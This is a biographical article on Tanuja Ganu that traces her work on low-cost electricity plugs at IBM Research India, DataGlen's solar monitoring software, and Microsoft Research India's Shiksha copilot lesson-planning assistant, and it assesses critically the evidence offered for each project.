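# Tanuja Ganu: from IBM Research and DataGlen to Microsoft Research India

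## Who is Tanuja Ganu?

Tanuja Ganu is an Indian computer scientist and engineer who works as a Director of Research Engineering at Microsoft Research India in Bengaluru. Before that, she built low-cost electricity devices at IBM Research India and co-founded DataGlen, which sells software for running solar plants and other energy equipment. On her current Microsoft Research profile, Ganu sorts her work into multimodal AI, AI agents, and deployments on the scale of whole populations.

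Most of this work builds on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Multimodal models take in images or video as well as text. Researchers score and compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks.

Much of Ganu's multimodal work involves building such benchmarks, which she and her co-authors use to find out where models misread a picture or lose track of how objects are arranged in space. She also works on methods that tie a model's reasoning more closely to the image. An AI agent is a system, usually built around an LLM, that plans and carries out a series of steps, often by operating other software. Ganu's listed work in this area includes agents that improve by learning from the results of their actions, agents with enough memory for long tasks, and tests of how well groups of agents withstand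 attacks. The deployments include Shiksha copilot, an assistant for government school teachers in the state of Telangana; a model for medical radiology; and Project Gecko, an effort to make AI work for people in India and Africa.

### From computer science to electricity

Ganu comes from a small town about 400 kilometers south of Mumbai. MIT Technology Review gave her age as 31 in an August 2014 list, repeated in Urenio Watch's *Innovative Companies* (2014), which puts her birth in 1982 or 1983. She took a first degree in computer science, then a master's in the same subject at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, where she specialized in machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data instead of following handwritten rules. Her IBM and Microsoft biographies don't name the university where she took her first degree or give the year of either degree.

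In IBM Research's *The energy to innovate*, an interview from August 2014, Ganu said the power cuts of her childhood had made her interested in energy. She credited her father, also an engineer, with teaching her practical engineering when the two of them had to fix appliances at home. She was looking for a field in which data analysis could help with "real societal problems", and during campus interviews she heard about the Smarter Energy group at IBM Research India, which combined computer science with electrical engineering. She did an internship with the group and joined it as an engineer in 2011. If she joined directly after her master's, she finished the degree at about that time.

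Ganu told this story to her employer's news blog in the month of a major award, and accounts given on such occasions tend to be simplified. Her job itself is not in doubt. MIT Technology Review (2014) listed her as a Technical Staff Member at IBM's India Research Laboratory, and Microsoft's later biographies describe her as a Research Engineer there. Her first project was nPlug, a device that sits between an appliance and the wall socket and shifts the appliance's running time away from peak demand. The team included engineers who knew embedded systems (the small computers inside devices) and power optimization. Ganu said she contributed the machine learning algorithms, which found patterns in measurements such as line voltage and frequency.

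By January 2018 she had published more than 20 scientific papers and held four US patents, according to The CEO Magazine's *DataGlen a vanguard unleashing limitless opportunities with robust DER management* (2018). The article is an admiring profile of the company, which probably supplied the figures.

### DataGlen and the move to Microsoft

Ganu founded DataGlen in 2015 with Deva P. Seetharam and Sunil Ghai, who had also worked at IBM Research. The *DataGlen Technologies* entry on IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, lists the same three founders. Seetharam had founded and led IBM Research India's Smarter Energy Systems group, and Ghai had worked on energy management in commercial buildings at IBM until January 2015. At DataGlen, Seetharam became chief executive, Ghai chief product officer and Ganu chief technology officer.

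Ganu must have left IBM within about a year of her 2014 award. MIT Technology Review still listed her at IBM on August 19, 2014, but its *35 Innovators Under 35 2015* (2015) lists her as "Cofounder, DataGlen". She continued to work on the same subject, but for different customers. IBM's researchers had designed nPlug for devices such as household water heaters, whereas DataGlen sold its services to companies that install solar plants or produce power from them.

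Neither Ganu's profiles nor Microsoft's biography of her gives the date she joined Microsoft. MIT Technology Review's *35 Innovators Under 35 2017* (2017) again lists her as a cofounder of DataGlen, and The CEO Magazine described her as its chief technology officer in January 2018. On October 20, 2020, the laboratory released a podcast episode, Microsoft Research's *Evaluating and validating research that aspires to societal impact* (2020), in which she spoke as the manager of its center for Societal Impact through Cloud and Artificial Intelligence (SCAI). She therefore joined between January 2018 and October 2020.

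A remark in the podcast may narrow this a little. Microsoft (2019) announced SCAI on August 21, 2019, as a center for taking projects from the laboratory to large-scale use. Ganu told her interviewer that "when we started thinking about SCAI projects last year" the center had invited proposals from outside partners, which suggests she was there in 2019. This is weak evidence, because people often say "we" about things their employer did before they arrived.

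Ganu introduced herself modestly to the podcast's listeners. "I'm not a full-time researcher," she said, describing herself as an engineer by training with a master's in computer science. She said she had spent the previous decade working between research and engineering, and that she was interested in taking a research idea through its whole incubation to see whether it works on a real problem. This was a fair description of her job as Research SDE (software development engineer) Manager, in which she managed a team of programmers, designers, computer scientists and social scientists. But it left out that she had by then been publishing research for about eight years.

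### From running SCAI to directing research engineering

Ganu's title has since changed. An undated Microsoft Research staff list, *Center for Societal impact through Cloud and Artificial Intelligence (SCAI)*, gives it as Principal Research SDE Manager ("principal" is a senior grade). In her current profile, she is Director of Research Engineering and describes leading SCAI in the past tense. The International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore (IIITB) also lists the newer title. None of these sources dates the change, but it came after she began working on generative AI, because an older version of her Microsoft Research profile shows her still leading SCAI and already working on Shiksha copilot.

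The two profiles also differ in emphasis. In the older one, Ganu listed her interests as applied AI and "AI for Social Good", and described testing generative AI in education, agriculture and healthcare. The newer one starts with multimodal models and agents and leaves the deployments until last. She now writes "My research focuses on" and omits the 2020 disclaimer.

Her publications shifted in the same direction. The ACL Anthology, an open archive of research on language and computing, lists twelve of her papers from 2021 to 2026 on its page *Tanuja Ganu*. The earliest is *GCM* (2021), which she wrote with Mohd Sanad Zaki Rizvi, Anirudh Srinivasan, Monojit Choudhury and Sunayana Sitaram. It presents a tool for generating code-mixed text, in which people switch between two languages within a sentence, as is common in multilingual communities. In *Too Brittle to Touch* (2022), Harshita Diddee,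 Ganu and three colleagues looked for ways to shrink translation models for languages with very little training data. All four of her 2026 papers instead test multimodal models or groups of agents.

Ganu is listed somewhere in the middle of the author list on the eight papers up to 2025, but last on the four from 2026. Computer scientists often keep the last position for the senior researcher on a project. Author order is a rough guide to who did what, but the change fits with a move from engineering other people's research ideas to directing her own research. Her most frequent co-authors in the archive are Kalika Bali and Akshay Nambi, with four papers each. Both were already leading or working on SCAI projects when Ganu described the center's work in 2020. Bali had started a translation project with Choudhury, and Nambi was on the team behind a system for automated driving tests.

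The archive covers only one field and leaves out the energy work. CSauthors, a computer science bibliographic database, lists at least 56 papers by her from 2012 to 2025 on its page *Tanuja Ganu*. That total includes preprints, which researchers post before or without formal publication, so it may count some work twice. The database also lists her at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in New York State. This looks like a mistake, or at best out of date, since both IBM and MIT Technology Review placed her at the Indian laboratory.

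### Honors

Ganu's best-known honor is her place on MIT Technology Review's 2014 list of Innovators Under 35, published that August. She was one of 35 people on the list and one of five in its energy category, alongside Miles Barr of Ubiquitous Energy and Sarah Kearney of the PRIME Coalition. Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, and Quoc Le of Google Brain were listed in other categories.

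MIT Technology Review began the list in 1999, intending to name 100 innovators, and had settled on 35 a year by the mid-2000s. The magazine says it looks for technical work that "promises to shape the coming decades", which can mean a new technology or a creative use of an existing one. Its editors described the selection process in the 2015 edition, and it was presumably much the same a year earlier. Hundreds of nominations come from the public, the editors and partners who publish regional versions of the list. The editors cut these to about 80 people, who submit descriptions of their work and letters of reference. Outside judges rate the finalists on originality and impact, and the editors make the final choice after considering those ratings.

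This is a serious filter, but it relies on experts' opinions of a written application and does not require a device to have worked at scale. In the same month as the award, Ganu told IBM Research that her team had tested prototypes in real-life settings but had not yet run a large pilot. The magazine's one-line summary, as Urenio Watch repeated it, also slightly misdescribed her work as simple devices that let consumers monitor India's power grid. nPlug's main purpose was to use its measurements to schedule when an appliance ran.

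In 2015, MIT Technology Review made Ganu one of its 26 outside judges, along with the roboticist Julie Shah and the neuroscientist Kay Tye, who had also been on the 2014 list. She served again in 2017 on a panel of 30 that also included Le. According to The CEO Magazine, she was a judge in 2016 as well.

It also mentions two awards from IBM, one for "Eminence and Excellence" and a "first invention plateau award". Because IBM gave them to its own employee, they carry less weight than an outside prize. The same applies to some of the press coverage Microsoft listed with the podcast. The list includes independent coverage in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, but also the IBM Research blog and a series on 26 innovations by 26 IBM women.

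In 2018 the Bangalore section of IEEE, the international body for electrical and electronics engineers, named Ganu its Woman Technologist of the Year, according to Microsoft's biography of her. IEEE Bangalore Section's *Industry Excellence Awards 2025* (2025) describes a recent edition of the prize, for which a jury of experts from the section picks people who have contributed to electrical engineering and related fields in India. Microsoft did not explain why Ganu was chosen. It may have been for her work at DataGlen, where she was still chief technology officer in January 2018, or for the earlier devices. The award is the most recent personal honor in any of her published biographies, and her current Microsoft profile lists no awards.

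## What did Ganu build at IBM Research and DataGlen?

After nPlug, her first project at IBM Research India, Ganu worked on two other inexpensive household devices. SocketWatch detects appliances that waste electricity, and iPlug directs the power from rooftop solar panels. The IBM devices, especially nPlug, are much better documented than her later work at DataGlen.

### India's shortage at peak hours

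Ganu's team designed nPlug for India, where electricity supply fell short of peak demand. *nPlug* (Ganu, Seetharam and colleagues, 2012) put the shortage at 12.9 percent of peak demand, although India had the world's fifth-largest installed generating capacity. *Cyber Physical Systems for Smarter Energy Grids* (Seetharam, Arya and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the IBM group's energy work, with Ganu among its twelve authors. It gave a peak shortage of 7.9 percent, or 12.3 gigawatts, for February 2013. Shortages vary from month to month, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the problem was shrinking.

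An electricity supplier can meet a short peak in demand by starting "peaker" power plants, which sit idle for most of the day, or by buying power on the wholesale market. Both are expensive. A supplier that charges a flat rate can't easily recover the cost, because its customers pay the same price at 7 PM as at 3 AM.

Another approach is demand-side management, which balances the grid by changing when and how much electricity consumers use. It works best with deferrable loads, which are appliances that can run earlier or later without harm to their users. These include storage water heaters, since the water stays hot for a while, as well as washing machines and electric cars, but not lights and fans. Ganu knew the manual version from childhood. She told IBM Research that her family had learned to fit cooking and cleaning around the power supply.

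Utilities usually encourage this with prices that vary by time of day or with control signals sent to appliances. Variable prices require suitable meters and attentive customers, while control signals require a communication network. In the 2012 paper, Ganu and colleagues argued that conditions in India usually favored only cheap solutions that relied very little on existing infrastructure.

### How nPlug works

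nPlug needs no signal from the utility because it gets its information from the wall socket. Ganu, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2013), in *Plug Arrangements For Alleviating Peak Loads*, set out the method step by step. This is a US patent application, which they filed in April 2012, a month before they presented the first nPlug paper.

The owner can set the earliest time the appliance may start, the latest time it must finish, how long it needs to run, and a "hold time", the shortest time it must stay on once started. In an example from Seetharam and colleagues, someone who leaves for work at about 8 AM wants the water heater to run for 30 minutes between 6 and 8 AM, so the plug may start it at any time from 6:00 to 7:30. If the owner enters nothing, the plug can work out the settings by recording when the appliance runs during an initial period.

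To choose a time, the plug detects when the grid is busy by measuring the line voltage, which falls as the load on the grid rises. The wires between the power station and the house resist current, so less voltage reaches the socket when consumers draw more current.

The plug averages its voltage readings over short periods, such as five minutes, to save memory. It labels each period as low, medium or high load by comparing the average with two thresholds. Then it looks at the same time of day over several days and takes the median label. If the load between 6:00 and 6:30 was high on at least four of the past seven mornings, the plug treats that half hour as a peak period. One unusual morning makes no difference. (A passage in the patent application has the labels the wrong way round, with low voltage counted as low load. This contradicts both the physics earlier in the document and the scheduling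 rule later in it, so it is probably a drafting error.)

The plug also monitors line frequency, which falls when demand outstrips generation, for instance after a fault at a power station. Such events don't recur at the same hour every day, so the plug can't learn them from a daily pattern. Instead, it keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the frequency. It treats any reading more than two standard deviations below the mean as a sign of imbalance and avoids switching the appliance on. A small chip can do this calculation without storing the whole history.

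The IBM interview with Ganu wrongly describes line voltage and frequency as how much energy the device uses and how often. Both are properties of the electricity supply, so the plug would measure about the same values with the heater off.

Suppose the plug has learned that the morning peak lasts from 6:00 to 7:00. The simplest rule is to start the heater at 7:00, the earliest time that avoids the peak. This works for one household, but if a thousand neighbors have the same habits and 2-kilowatt heaters, their plugs will create a new 2-megawatt peak at 7:00. Ganu and colleagues therefore proposed that each plug choose at random among the permitted times. With half-hour slots, about half the heaters would start at 7:00 and the rest at 7:30.

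Their most elaborate method also accounts for the current load on the grid. They modeled it on carrier-sense multiple access, which lets computers share a communication channel. A computer checks whether the channel is free before it transmits, and if it is busy, the computer waits a random time and tries again. An nPlug checks the voltage instead, so the team called its version grid-sense multiple access.

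In the water heater example, two hours remain at 6:00, which is enough for four runs of 30 minutes. The plug therefore picks one of the next four slots at random. When that slot arrives, it reads the voltage *v* and switches the heater on with probability

p = (v − V_low) / (V_high − V_low)

Here V_low and V_high are the lower and upper limits of the grid's safe operating voltage, which the plug estimates from its own readings. The probability is 0 below V_low and 1 above V_high. If the limits were 210 and 230 volts, a reading of 225 volts would give a probability of 0.75. About three-quarters of the plugs that checked then would switch on, and the rest would try again later, with fewer slots to choose from as the deadline approached.

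By this formula alone, a plug that still measured very low voltage at 7:30 would leave the heater off and its owner without hot water. The patent application allows for an override switch. A later journal paper, *nPlug* (Ganu, Seetharam and colleagues, 2013), describes plugs that reduce peaks "whenever possible without violating the requirements of consumers".

The plug can split long jobs into pieces. Four hours of charging for an electric car could become eight half-hour pieces, and the plug would check the grid again before each one. Shorter pieces let it react faster but mean more switching on and off.

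Engineering for Change's *Six global development engineers are honored in MIT’s 35 under 35* (2014) wrongly describes an nPlug as communicating with other nPlugs. According to the journal paper, the plugs need no communication infrastructure, and Seetharam and colleagues also list nPlug as requiring no network. The mistake is understandable because the plugs do affect one another. When many heaters come on, the voltage drops, and the plugs that are still waiting can measure the drop.

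### Did nPlug reduce peak demand?

All the evidence for nPlug comes from the team that built it. For the 2012 and 2013 papers, the researchers tested some of its functions on both synthetic data and real data from energy monitors on individual plugs. Ganu told IBM Research in August 2014 that prototypes used in real-life settings had correctly moved loads such as storage water heaters to off-peak hours without inconveniencing the owners. She did not say how many homes took part or for how long.

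The most impressive result is a cut in peak load of up to 45 percent, which Ganu reported in the same interview. That figure is the best case from simulations of thousands of nPlugs. Such results depend heavily on how many homes have a plug and how much of their demand can wait. Ganu called the mix of deferrable loads realistic but gave no details.

A large field trial would also have tested whether the voltage at one socket reliably indicates the load on the wider grid. The patent application derives the relationship from a simplified system with one generator, one line and one load. In a real network, the voltage in a house also depends on neighborhood wiring and on the equipment utilities use to regulate voltage. Seetharam and colleagues say their data confirmed that voltage falls as load rises, but a plug that mostly detects the load on its own street could avoid that street's peak instead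 of the grid's.

The plugs did better on cost. According to the same review, the prototype cost about $30 to make in batches of fewer than 100, and the team estimated about $15 in batches of more than 100,000. The plugs worked with existing appliances, and a utility could introduce them a few at a time. They also needed no regulatory approval, because they did not depend on new prices or smart meters.

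But without variable prices, a household has little reason to buy an nPlug. On a flat rate, heating water costs the same at 7:30 as at 6:00, and the savings go to the supplier. Ganu suggested that utilities could subsidize nPlugs for heavy deferrable loads, such as electric car chargers.

There is no sign that anyone has run a large pilot since that interview. The patent went to Universiti Brunei Darussalam (UBD), IBM's research partner on the devices. UBD's *Plug Arrangements for Alleviating Peak Loads* dates the US grant to August 29, 2017, when Ganu was already at DataGlen. It lists her as an inventor along with Seetharam, Shivkumar Kalyanaraman of IBM, and Liyanage Chandratilak De Silva, who was based in Brunei. The patent is not evidence that anyone is using the design. Ganu's current Microsoft Research profile credits her with co-inventing nPlug but mentions no product or deployment.

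Other researchers have since taken up the general idea in India. J-PAL's *Plug Adoption and Use for Smarter Energy (PAUSE) Demand* describes a separate project that uses smart plugs and switches to monitor and control individual devices.

### SocketWatch and iPlug

SocketWatch, a project Ganu led, also sits between an appliance and the wall socket, but it is designed to detect wasted electricity. In an initial learning phase, it measures voltage, current, frequency and phase angle (the lag between current and voltage). From these it calculates active power, which does useful work or produces heat, and reactive power, which flows back and forth between the supply and parts such as motor coils. Together, these two values give a more distinctive picture of an appliance than its total consumption would.

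The device uses these measurements to model the appliance's normal behavior: the power levels at which it runs, how long and how often it stays at each, and how it moves between them. In the monitoring phase, SocketWatch compares new measurements with the model and alerts the owner if they differ markedly. It can also switch off an idling appliance. Ganu gave the example of a refrigerator with a dry, cracked door seal, which she said would use about 50 percent more electricity than its rating.

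*SocketWatch* (Ganu, Rahayu et al., 2014) reported real-world experiments with several appliances. Ganu said in an August 2014 interview that the device could pinpoint leaking refrigerator seals, as well as blocked filters and obstructed fans in air conditioners. This claim is narrower than nPlug's and easier to check, because a researcher can block a filter and see whether the device detects it. But if a refrigerator is already faulty during the learning phase, SocketWatch will learn the fault as normal.

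In its announcement of SocketWatch, IBM Research quoted Ganu as saying that people could save around 30 percent of the electricity they use at home and at work. She was estimating potential savings, not reporting a test of the device. IBM described SocketWatch as ready to license but had set no date for its availability. It had a simpler route to market than nPlug because the buyer would also get the lower electricity bill. Ganu thought it could go directly to consumers, or that manufacturers could build it into their appliances.

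iPlug was the newest of the three in August 2014. It was meant for homes with their own power source, such as rooftop solar panels, and it would decide whether to use the electricity, store it or send it to the grid. During peak hours it would send power to the most heavily loaded phase. (Power grids deliver electricity over three sets of live wires, called phases, and some carry more load than others.) Ganu described what iPlug was for but, unlike with the other two devices, reported no tests of it.

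### DataGlen's solar software

iPlug pointed towards the business of DataGlen, whose founders, Ganu, Seetharam and Ghai, were all co-authors of the 2013 review. In a talk at a data conference, Seetharam (2017), in *The Fifth Elephant 2017*, described an electricity industry that was moving from large central power stations to many smaller sources, and used the management of solar plants as the main example. Solar output changes with the weather, many plants are in remote places, and trained site engineers are hard to find. DataGlen sold software to help with this.

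DataGlen collected data from hundreds of sites on one online platform, unlike nPlug, which did all its analysis inside the plug and needed no network.

DataGlen's main product was SunDash, a subscription service for companies that own or maintain solar plants. A sales presentation (DataGlen, 2018) describes how it works. SunDash collects readings from meters, sensors and inverters (which convert the panels' direct current to alternating current), and uses machine learning to fill gaps in the data. It compares each plant's output with a forecast or a standard simulation program's prediction. If a plant falls short, SunDash breaks down the loss by cause, such as dirt on the panels, equipment failure or a grid outage. It can then recommend cleaning, or open a repair ticket that shows how much energy and revenue is being lost. The general idea is similar to SocketWatch's, but SunDash monitors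 a solar plant instead of a refrigerator.

The company also offered SunStore, which decided when to charge and discharge batteries, and SunPro, for customers who both produce and consume electricity. In January 2018, The CEO Magazine mentioned another product, an operating system called DERitos. Much like nPlug, it was meant to adjust demand and storage to suit the grid while respecting consumers' preferences. The sales presentation does not name it.

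It is hard to tell what Ganu herself built at DataGlen. As chief technology officer, she was presumably responsible for the platform and its algorithms, but the company credited its expertise to the founding team as a whole. Seetharam usually spoke for the company in public. When DataGlen won an award for best startup at Energy Storage India 2018, he discussed its work with Emerging Tech Radio (2018).

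The available figures suggest that the business grew quickly, though they all come from the company or its founders. According to the January 2018 magazine profile, SunDash monitored more than 225 sites in India, with over 250 megawatts of capacity. The sales presentation from later that year lists more than 400 plants and 450 megawatts-peak (the output of the panels under standard test conditions) across India, Australia, the United Arab Emirates, Spain and Kenya. The figures do not show how much extra electricity the plants produced because of the software.

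The magazine profile does give a figure for that: an increase of about 7.5 million units (kilowatt-hours) over the previous year. Solar plants with a capacity of 250 megawatts would generate very roughly 375 million kilowatt-hours a year in India, so the gain would be about 2 percent. This is believable for software that finds dirty panels and broken equipment, but the profile does not explain what the company compared its output with.

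By its own account, DataGlen was one of 12 companies chosen from 400 applicants in 2017 for Free Electrons, an international program in which utilities work with energy startups. By 2018, it was also working with utilities in Australia and Portugal on smart-grid projects. Its preventive maintenance project won a best project award at Microsoft Research's 2018 summer school, the earliest known link between the company and Ganu's next employer.

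In her current Microsoft Research profile, Ganu credits DataGlen with more than 800 megawatts of resources on three continents. She does not date the figure, and it may include equipment other than solar panels. The five countries in the 2018 presentation are on four continents, which does not fit easily with the profile's three.

It is unclear what happened to DataGlen after Ganu left. An undated IndiaAI entry lists nine people at the company, and no report of a sale or closure has been found.

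## How has Ganu taken AI research into schools and public services?

At IBM and DataGlen, Ganu built products with her own teams. As head of SCAI at Microsoft Research India, she instead tested research ideas, often other people's, with outside organizations. The best-documented result is Shiksha copilot, which helps government school teachers plan lessons.

### How SCAI chose its projects

In the 2020 podcast, Ganu told Microsoft Research that SCAI looked for five things in a project:

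- a significant real-world problem, and the potential to scale
- interesting research challenges for the team
- credible partners who knew the field and could help deploy and evaluate the work
- a rigorous plan for evaluating its impact
- a feasible way for the project to "graduate" within two or three years

The center's first call for proposals drew more than 150 applications, from which it picked a few.

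A project graduated when SCAI had finished its part and others could carry on the work. Ganu said that either a new organization could take over or SCAI could publish the software for charities and companies to build on. Everwell, for example, was the new organization that took over 99DOTS, a project that Bill Thies and others at Microsoft Research had started to help people with tuberculosis keep taking their medicine.

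Ganu said the projects were too varied for a single measure of success. Each team had to work out whether the technology helped with its own problem. This is reasonable, but it makes the center as a whole hard to judge. It also meant a project could spread widely before anyone knew its long-term effects, as happened with HAMS.

### Driving tests, air sensors and translation

HAMS (Harnessing Automobiles for Safety) began when Akshay Nambi was an intern at the laboratory, working with Venkat Padmanabhan. Ganu also named Satish Sangameswaran as one of the people who started it. In Microsoft Research's *Building AI for population-scale systems with Akshay Nambi*, Nambi explained that HAMS runs on an ordinary $100 to $200 smartphone mounted on a car's windshield. One camera films the driver and the other the road. If the phone's accelerometer detects sharp braking, the software checks how close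 the car in front was and whether the driver was distracted or tired.

India's government was looking for a way to automate driving tests, a use the team had not planned for HAMS. In 2019, the researchers installed HAMS at the transport office in Dehradun, in northern India. It checked whether the person at the wheel was the registered candidate, whether candidates wore seat belts and looked in their mirrors, and how well they parked in reverse. The team then made the software public, and its partners took it to other states.

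By the time of the interview, about 28 offices were using HAMS. Nambi said about 60 percent of candidates passed, compared with more than 90 percent in manual tests. The lower pass rate suggests that the automated test is stricter, but not necessarily that it prevents accidents. Nearly five years after the first deployment, the team was studying the effect on accidents with the economist Michael Kremer. Nambi called the early results positive but gave no figures.

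Dependable IoT deals with faulty sensors in the Internet of Things (IoT), or networks of connected devices. A broken sensor often keeps sending readings that look normal, so Nambi's team recorded the electrical "fingerprint" of a working sensor to let software detect faults without relying on the readings. Startups used the method to show that their low-cost air pollution sensors were reliable. The method resembles SocketWatch, which also learned the electrical behavior of a healthy device. However, Ganu did not claim to have invented the Dependable IoT method, and Nambi described it as his own team's work.

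Kalika Bali and Monojit Choudhury started the translation project INMT (Interactive Neural Machine Translation). Ganu said in 2020 that commercial translation tools covered only about 100 of the world's more than 7,000 spoken languages. Most of the others are low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training a model. INMT starts with a rough model trained on whatever text exists, which offers suggestions while a person translates. The finished translations become new training data, which should improve the suggestions.

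Three nonprofits were trying out INMT. Pratham Books wanted to translate children's stories, Translators Without Borders was interested in Tigrinya, a language of Ethiopia, and CGNet Swara was collecting sentences in Hindi and Gondi. SCAI had already graduated the project by making its code public.

### Ganu's case for inclusive AI

Ganu set out her views most fully in June 2024, in a panel discussion with colleagues, *Generative AI for Global Impact*, at an online Microsoft event. Jacki O'Neill, who directs Microsoft's research laboratory in Nairobi, chaired it. Ganu said that generative AI was already helping programmers and office workers. She wanted it to work for everyone else too, but saw four challenges.

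The first was to let people use AI in thousands of languages without losing the nuances of their own culture. The second was infrastructure and cost, since many people have only a basic phone, an unreliable connection and little money. The third was that people differ in literacy and in what they need because of a disability. The fourth was to widen the principles of responsible AI to include equity, access and inclusion.

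Ganu's team had already met the second challenge with nPlug, which they designed to work without a network. The fourth was the vaguest, because Ganu did not say which existing principles fell short or what a developer would have to do differently.

To build such systems, she recommended participatory design, in which future users, especially those from underserved groups, help shape a product from the start. She also recommended keeping an expert in the loop who can check and override what the AI produces. She gave Shiksha copilot as an example of both.

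### How a teacher gets a lesson plan

According to an October 2023 Microsoft Research article about the tool, a lesson plan sets out what pupils should learn, how to teach it and how to check that they have understood it. Teachers in Karnataka, the state that includes Bengaluru, must submit written plans to the school authorities. Microsoft's partner there was the Sikshana Foundation, a nonprofit that works with public schools.

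*Shiksha Copilot* (Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the system. Before the team built the system, the partner held group discussions with 29 teachers. The teachers asked for lesson plans that followed the state curriculum, suited schools with little equipment and used the 5E format that Karnataka requires. The format divides a lesson into five stages: engage, explore, explain, elaborate and evaluate.

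To tie the plans to the curriculum, the team converted the textbooks for four subjects in grades 5 to 10 into searchable text. To write a plan, the system looks up relevant textbook passages and gives them to an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

The LLM first drafts a list of learning objectives. A curator, an experienced or student teacher with a degree in the subject, corrects the list, and the LLM uses it to write a plan in English. The curator then checks the plan section by section. A second, smaller AI model translates it into Kannada, Karnataka's main language, and a Kannada-speaking curator checks the translation.

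Teachers receive the plan only after that. They can open it on a phone or computer, make a copy and edit it, then use it in a classroom without a screen or internet connection.

In the Karnataka trial, most teachers chose from the curated plans and could not ask the AI for an entirely new one. The partner limited that option, along with two chatbots, to 146 "power users", partly to keep costs predictable.

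Ganu wanted the examples to be local as well. She said a lesson on a balanced diet might mention biryani or ragi mudde, a dish made from finger millet. Teachers in the trial liked this approach. One science lesson explained rust through the salty air of coastal Karnataka. But some pupils could not relate to examples from distant parts of the state. Some "beginner" material also assumed skills that pupils did not have.

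Teachers also complained that the plans had no pictures or videos, although the launch press release, quoted in The Hindu, had listed short videos among the tool's features.

Ganu said the team had deliberately started with teachers instead of pupils. A teacher can spot a mistake and correct it, whereas a child may learn the mistake. Pupils would benefit through their teachers at first, and the team could extend the tool to them later.

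### From 50 teachers to 30,000

The team first ran a six-month pilot with about 50 teachers. Nambi said the time needed to plan a lesson had fallen from about 60 minutes to five, but he did not explain how the team had measured this. When Ganu spoke on the panel, she was preparing a pilot with 1,000 teachers.

Karnataka's school education department signed an agreement with Sikshana and Microsoft Research India to run the program, according to Deccan Herald's *AI to train govt school teachers to improve learning outcomes*. The state's education minister, Madhu Bangarappa, said the assistant would "train teachers and improve the learning outcomes among students". The larger pilot ran from December 2024 to March 2025 and included 1,043 teachers from 757 schools.

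Officials from the neighboring state of Telangana spent a day in Bengaluru studying the tool, according to Telangana Today's *Soon AI tool to be used to enhance Telangana govt teachers training*. By October 2026, the team was testing it with about 30,000 teachers there. The figure comes from Cornell University's news service, via a local news site's report, *Cornell study finds AI lesson planner saved teachers time* (2026). Ganu's Microsoft Research profile describes the tool as deployed across the state for secondary and higher secondary teachers.

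The main language of Telangana is Telugu, so the team can't simply reuse the Kannada plans.

### Did Shiksha copilot save time?

The main evidence comes from the study of the Karnataka pilot. The study's nine authors, including Ganu and Nambi, work at Cornell or Microsoft Research India. Ganu and Aditya Vashistha of Cornell, the last two authors, contributed equally. The team had also designed the tool, so the evaluation was not independent.

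The researchers analyzed the system's usage records and interviewed 22 teachers, 17 curators and the four mentors who trained the teachers. They also surveyed 601 teachers before the pilot, and 406 of them completed a second survey three months into it.

Those 406 teachers reported spending an average of 2.02 fewer hours per week on lesson planning, though this varied widely (standard deviation 4.1 hours). Stress from teaching demands fell by 0.72 points on a seven-point scale.

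The study had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from the time of year. The teachers who dropped out may also have found the tool less useful than those who stayed. Mentors who had trained the teachers sent them the survey.

The usage records are another reason for caution. About 61 percent of users logged in on only one day and made an average of 2.62 plans. Teachers said a plan had previously taken them 45 to 90 minutes, so even if the tool had cut this to zero, 2.62 plans would have saved less than four hours over the ten-week term. Yet the less active users in the survey reported saving 1.5 hours a week, or 15 hours over the term. The plans may also have saved them time on day-to-day preparation, but the gap is large.

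The tool plausibly saved some time, since most teachers said in interviews that they could now finish the required paperwork in under 15 minutes. One had submitted the same plans every year "just for records". Some of the benefit therefore came from speeding up a task the authorities had imposed, and the tool did not reduce other administrative work. One teacher worked at a school where three teachers handled seven classes.

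Teachers also said they were using more classroom activities and lecturing less. The researchers did not measure whether pupils learned more, so the study can't confirm the minister's prediction. Nambi said in the podcast that the team was studying the effect on pupils, but no results appear to be available yet.

### Who checks the AI's work?

The study's results, especially those for Kannada, also strongly support Ganu's argument for having an expert check the material. Curators edited 94.4 percent of the sections in 26 Kannada plans, almost always to fix the language. In one case, the AI had used the word for eyeglasses instead of the word for mirrors.

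The English plans were much better. Curators rated 96.13 percent of 7,744 sections as suitable for classroom use, and most of their edits only changed the formatting. But they also found wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, which pupils might have learned. The learning objectives needed extensive corrections before the AI could write a good plan.

These figures depend on how carefully the curators worked. Only one curator reviewed each plan, and individual curators edited from none to about 17 percent of the English sections. Differences between curators explained nearly four times as much of the variation as differences between subjects. Some sections may have passed unchanged because their reviewer was lenient.

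It is less clear that the teacher is the right expert. Teachers edited only about 1.5 percent of the plans they copied. In interviews, they said they adapted the plans in their heads and drew on other materials, which is plausible for teachers who average 14 to 16 years' experience. But the usage records don't show whether a teacher did this or never checked the plan. And because curators had already corrected most of the errors, the pilot didn't really test whether teachers would catch them.

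The tool could save teachers time partly because 23 curators checked the plans once for everyone, work that the partner funded with philanthropic grants. If each teacher had needed to rewrite nearly every section of a Kannada plan, much of the saving would probably have disappeared. The two hours a week that teachers reported saving do not account for the time the curators spent.

This arrangement works well when many teachers use the same plan, but it needs enough curators. The researchers analyzed 965 curated plans in English and 26 in Kannada, although every school in the pilot taught in Kannada. Teachers made 1,480 copies of Kannada plans. If those 26 were the only ones available, teachers copied each about 57 times, compared with about four for each English plan. When there was no Kannada version, they used the English one. Expert checking was therefore scarcer in Kannada, where it was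 needed most, and the same could happen with Telugu.

According to IT Brief's *Indian teachers co-design AI tool with Microsoft for enhanced learning*, Ganu also mentioned safeguards that do not depend on an expert, including careful prompt design, intensive testing and content filtering. These can help keep out harmful material, but a content filter is unlikely to detect unnatural-sounding Kannada.

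### VeLLM and the newer projects

Shiksha copilot is part of Project VeLLM, short for "uniVersal Empowerment with Large Language Models". Ganu told the panel that education, farming and healthcare projects repeatedly faced the same problems. People needed to use AI in their own languages, and much of the necessary knowledge was on paper or in pictures. VeLLM offers shared software components for such tasks, so developers do not have to start from scratch. The intended users include teachers, farmers and small business owners, according to Microsoft's *India’s schoolteachers are drafting better lesson plans faster, thanks to a copilot*.

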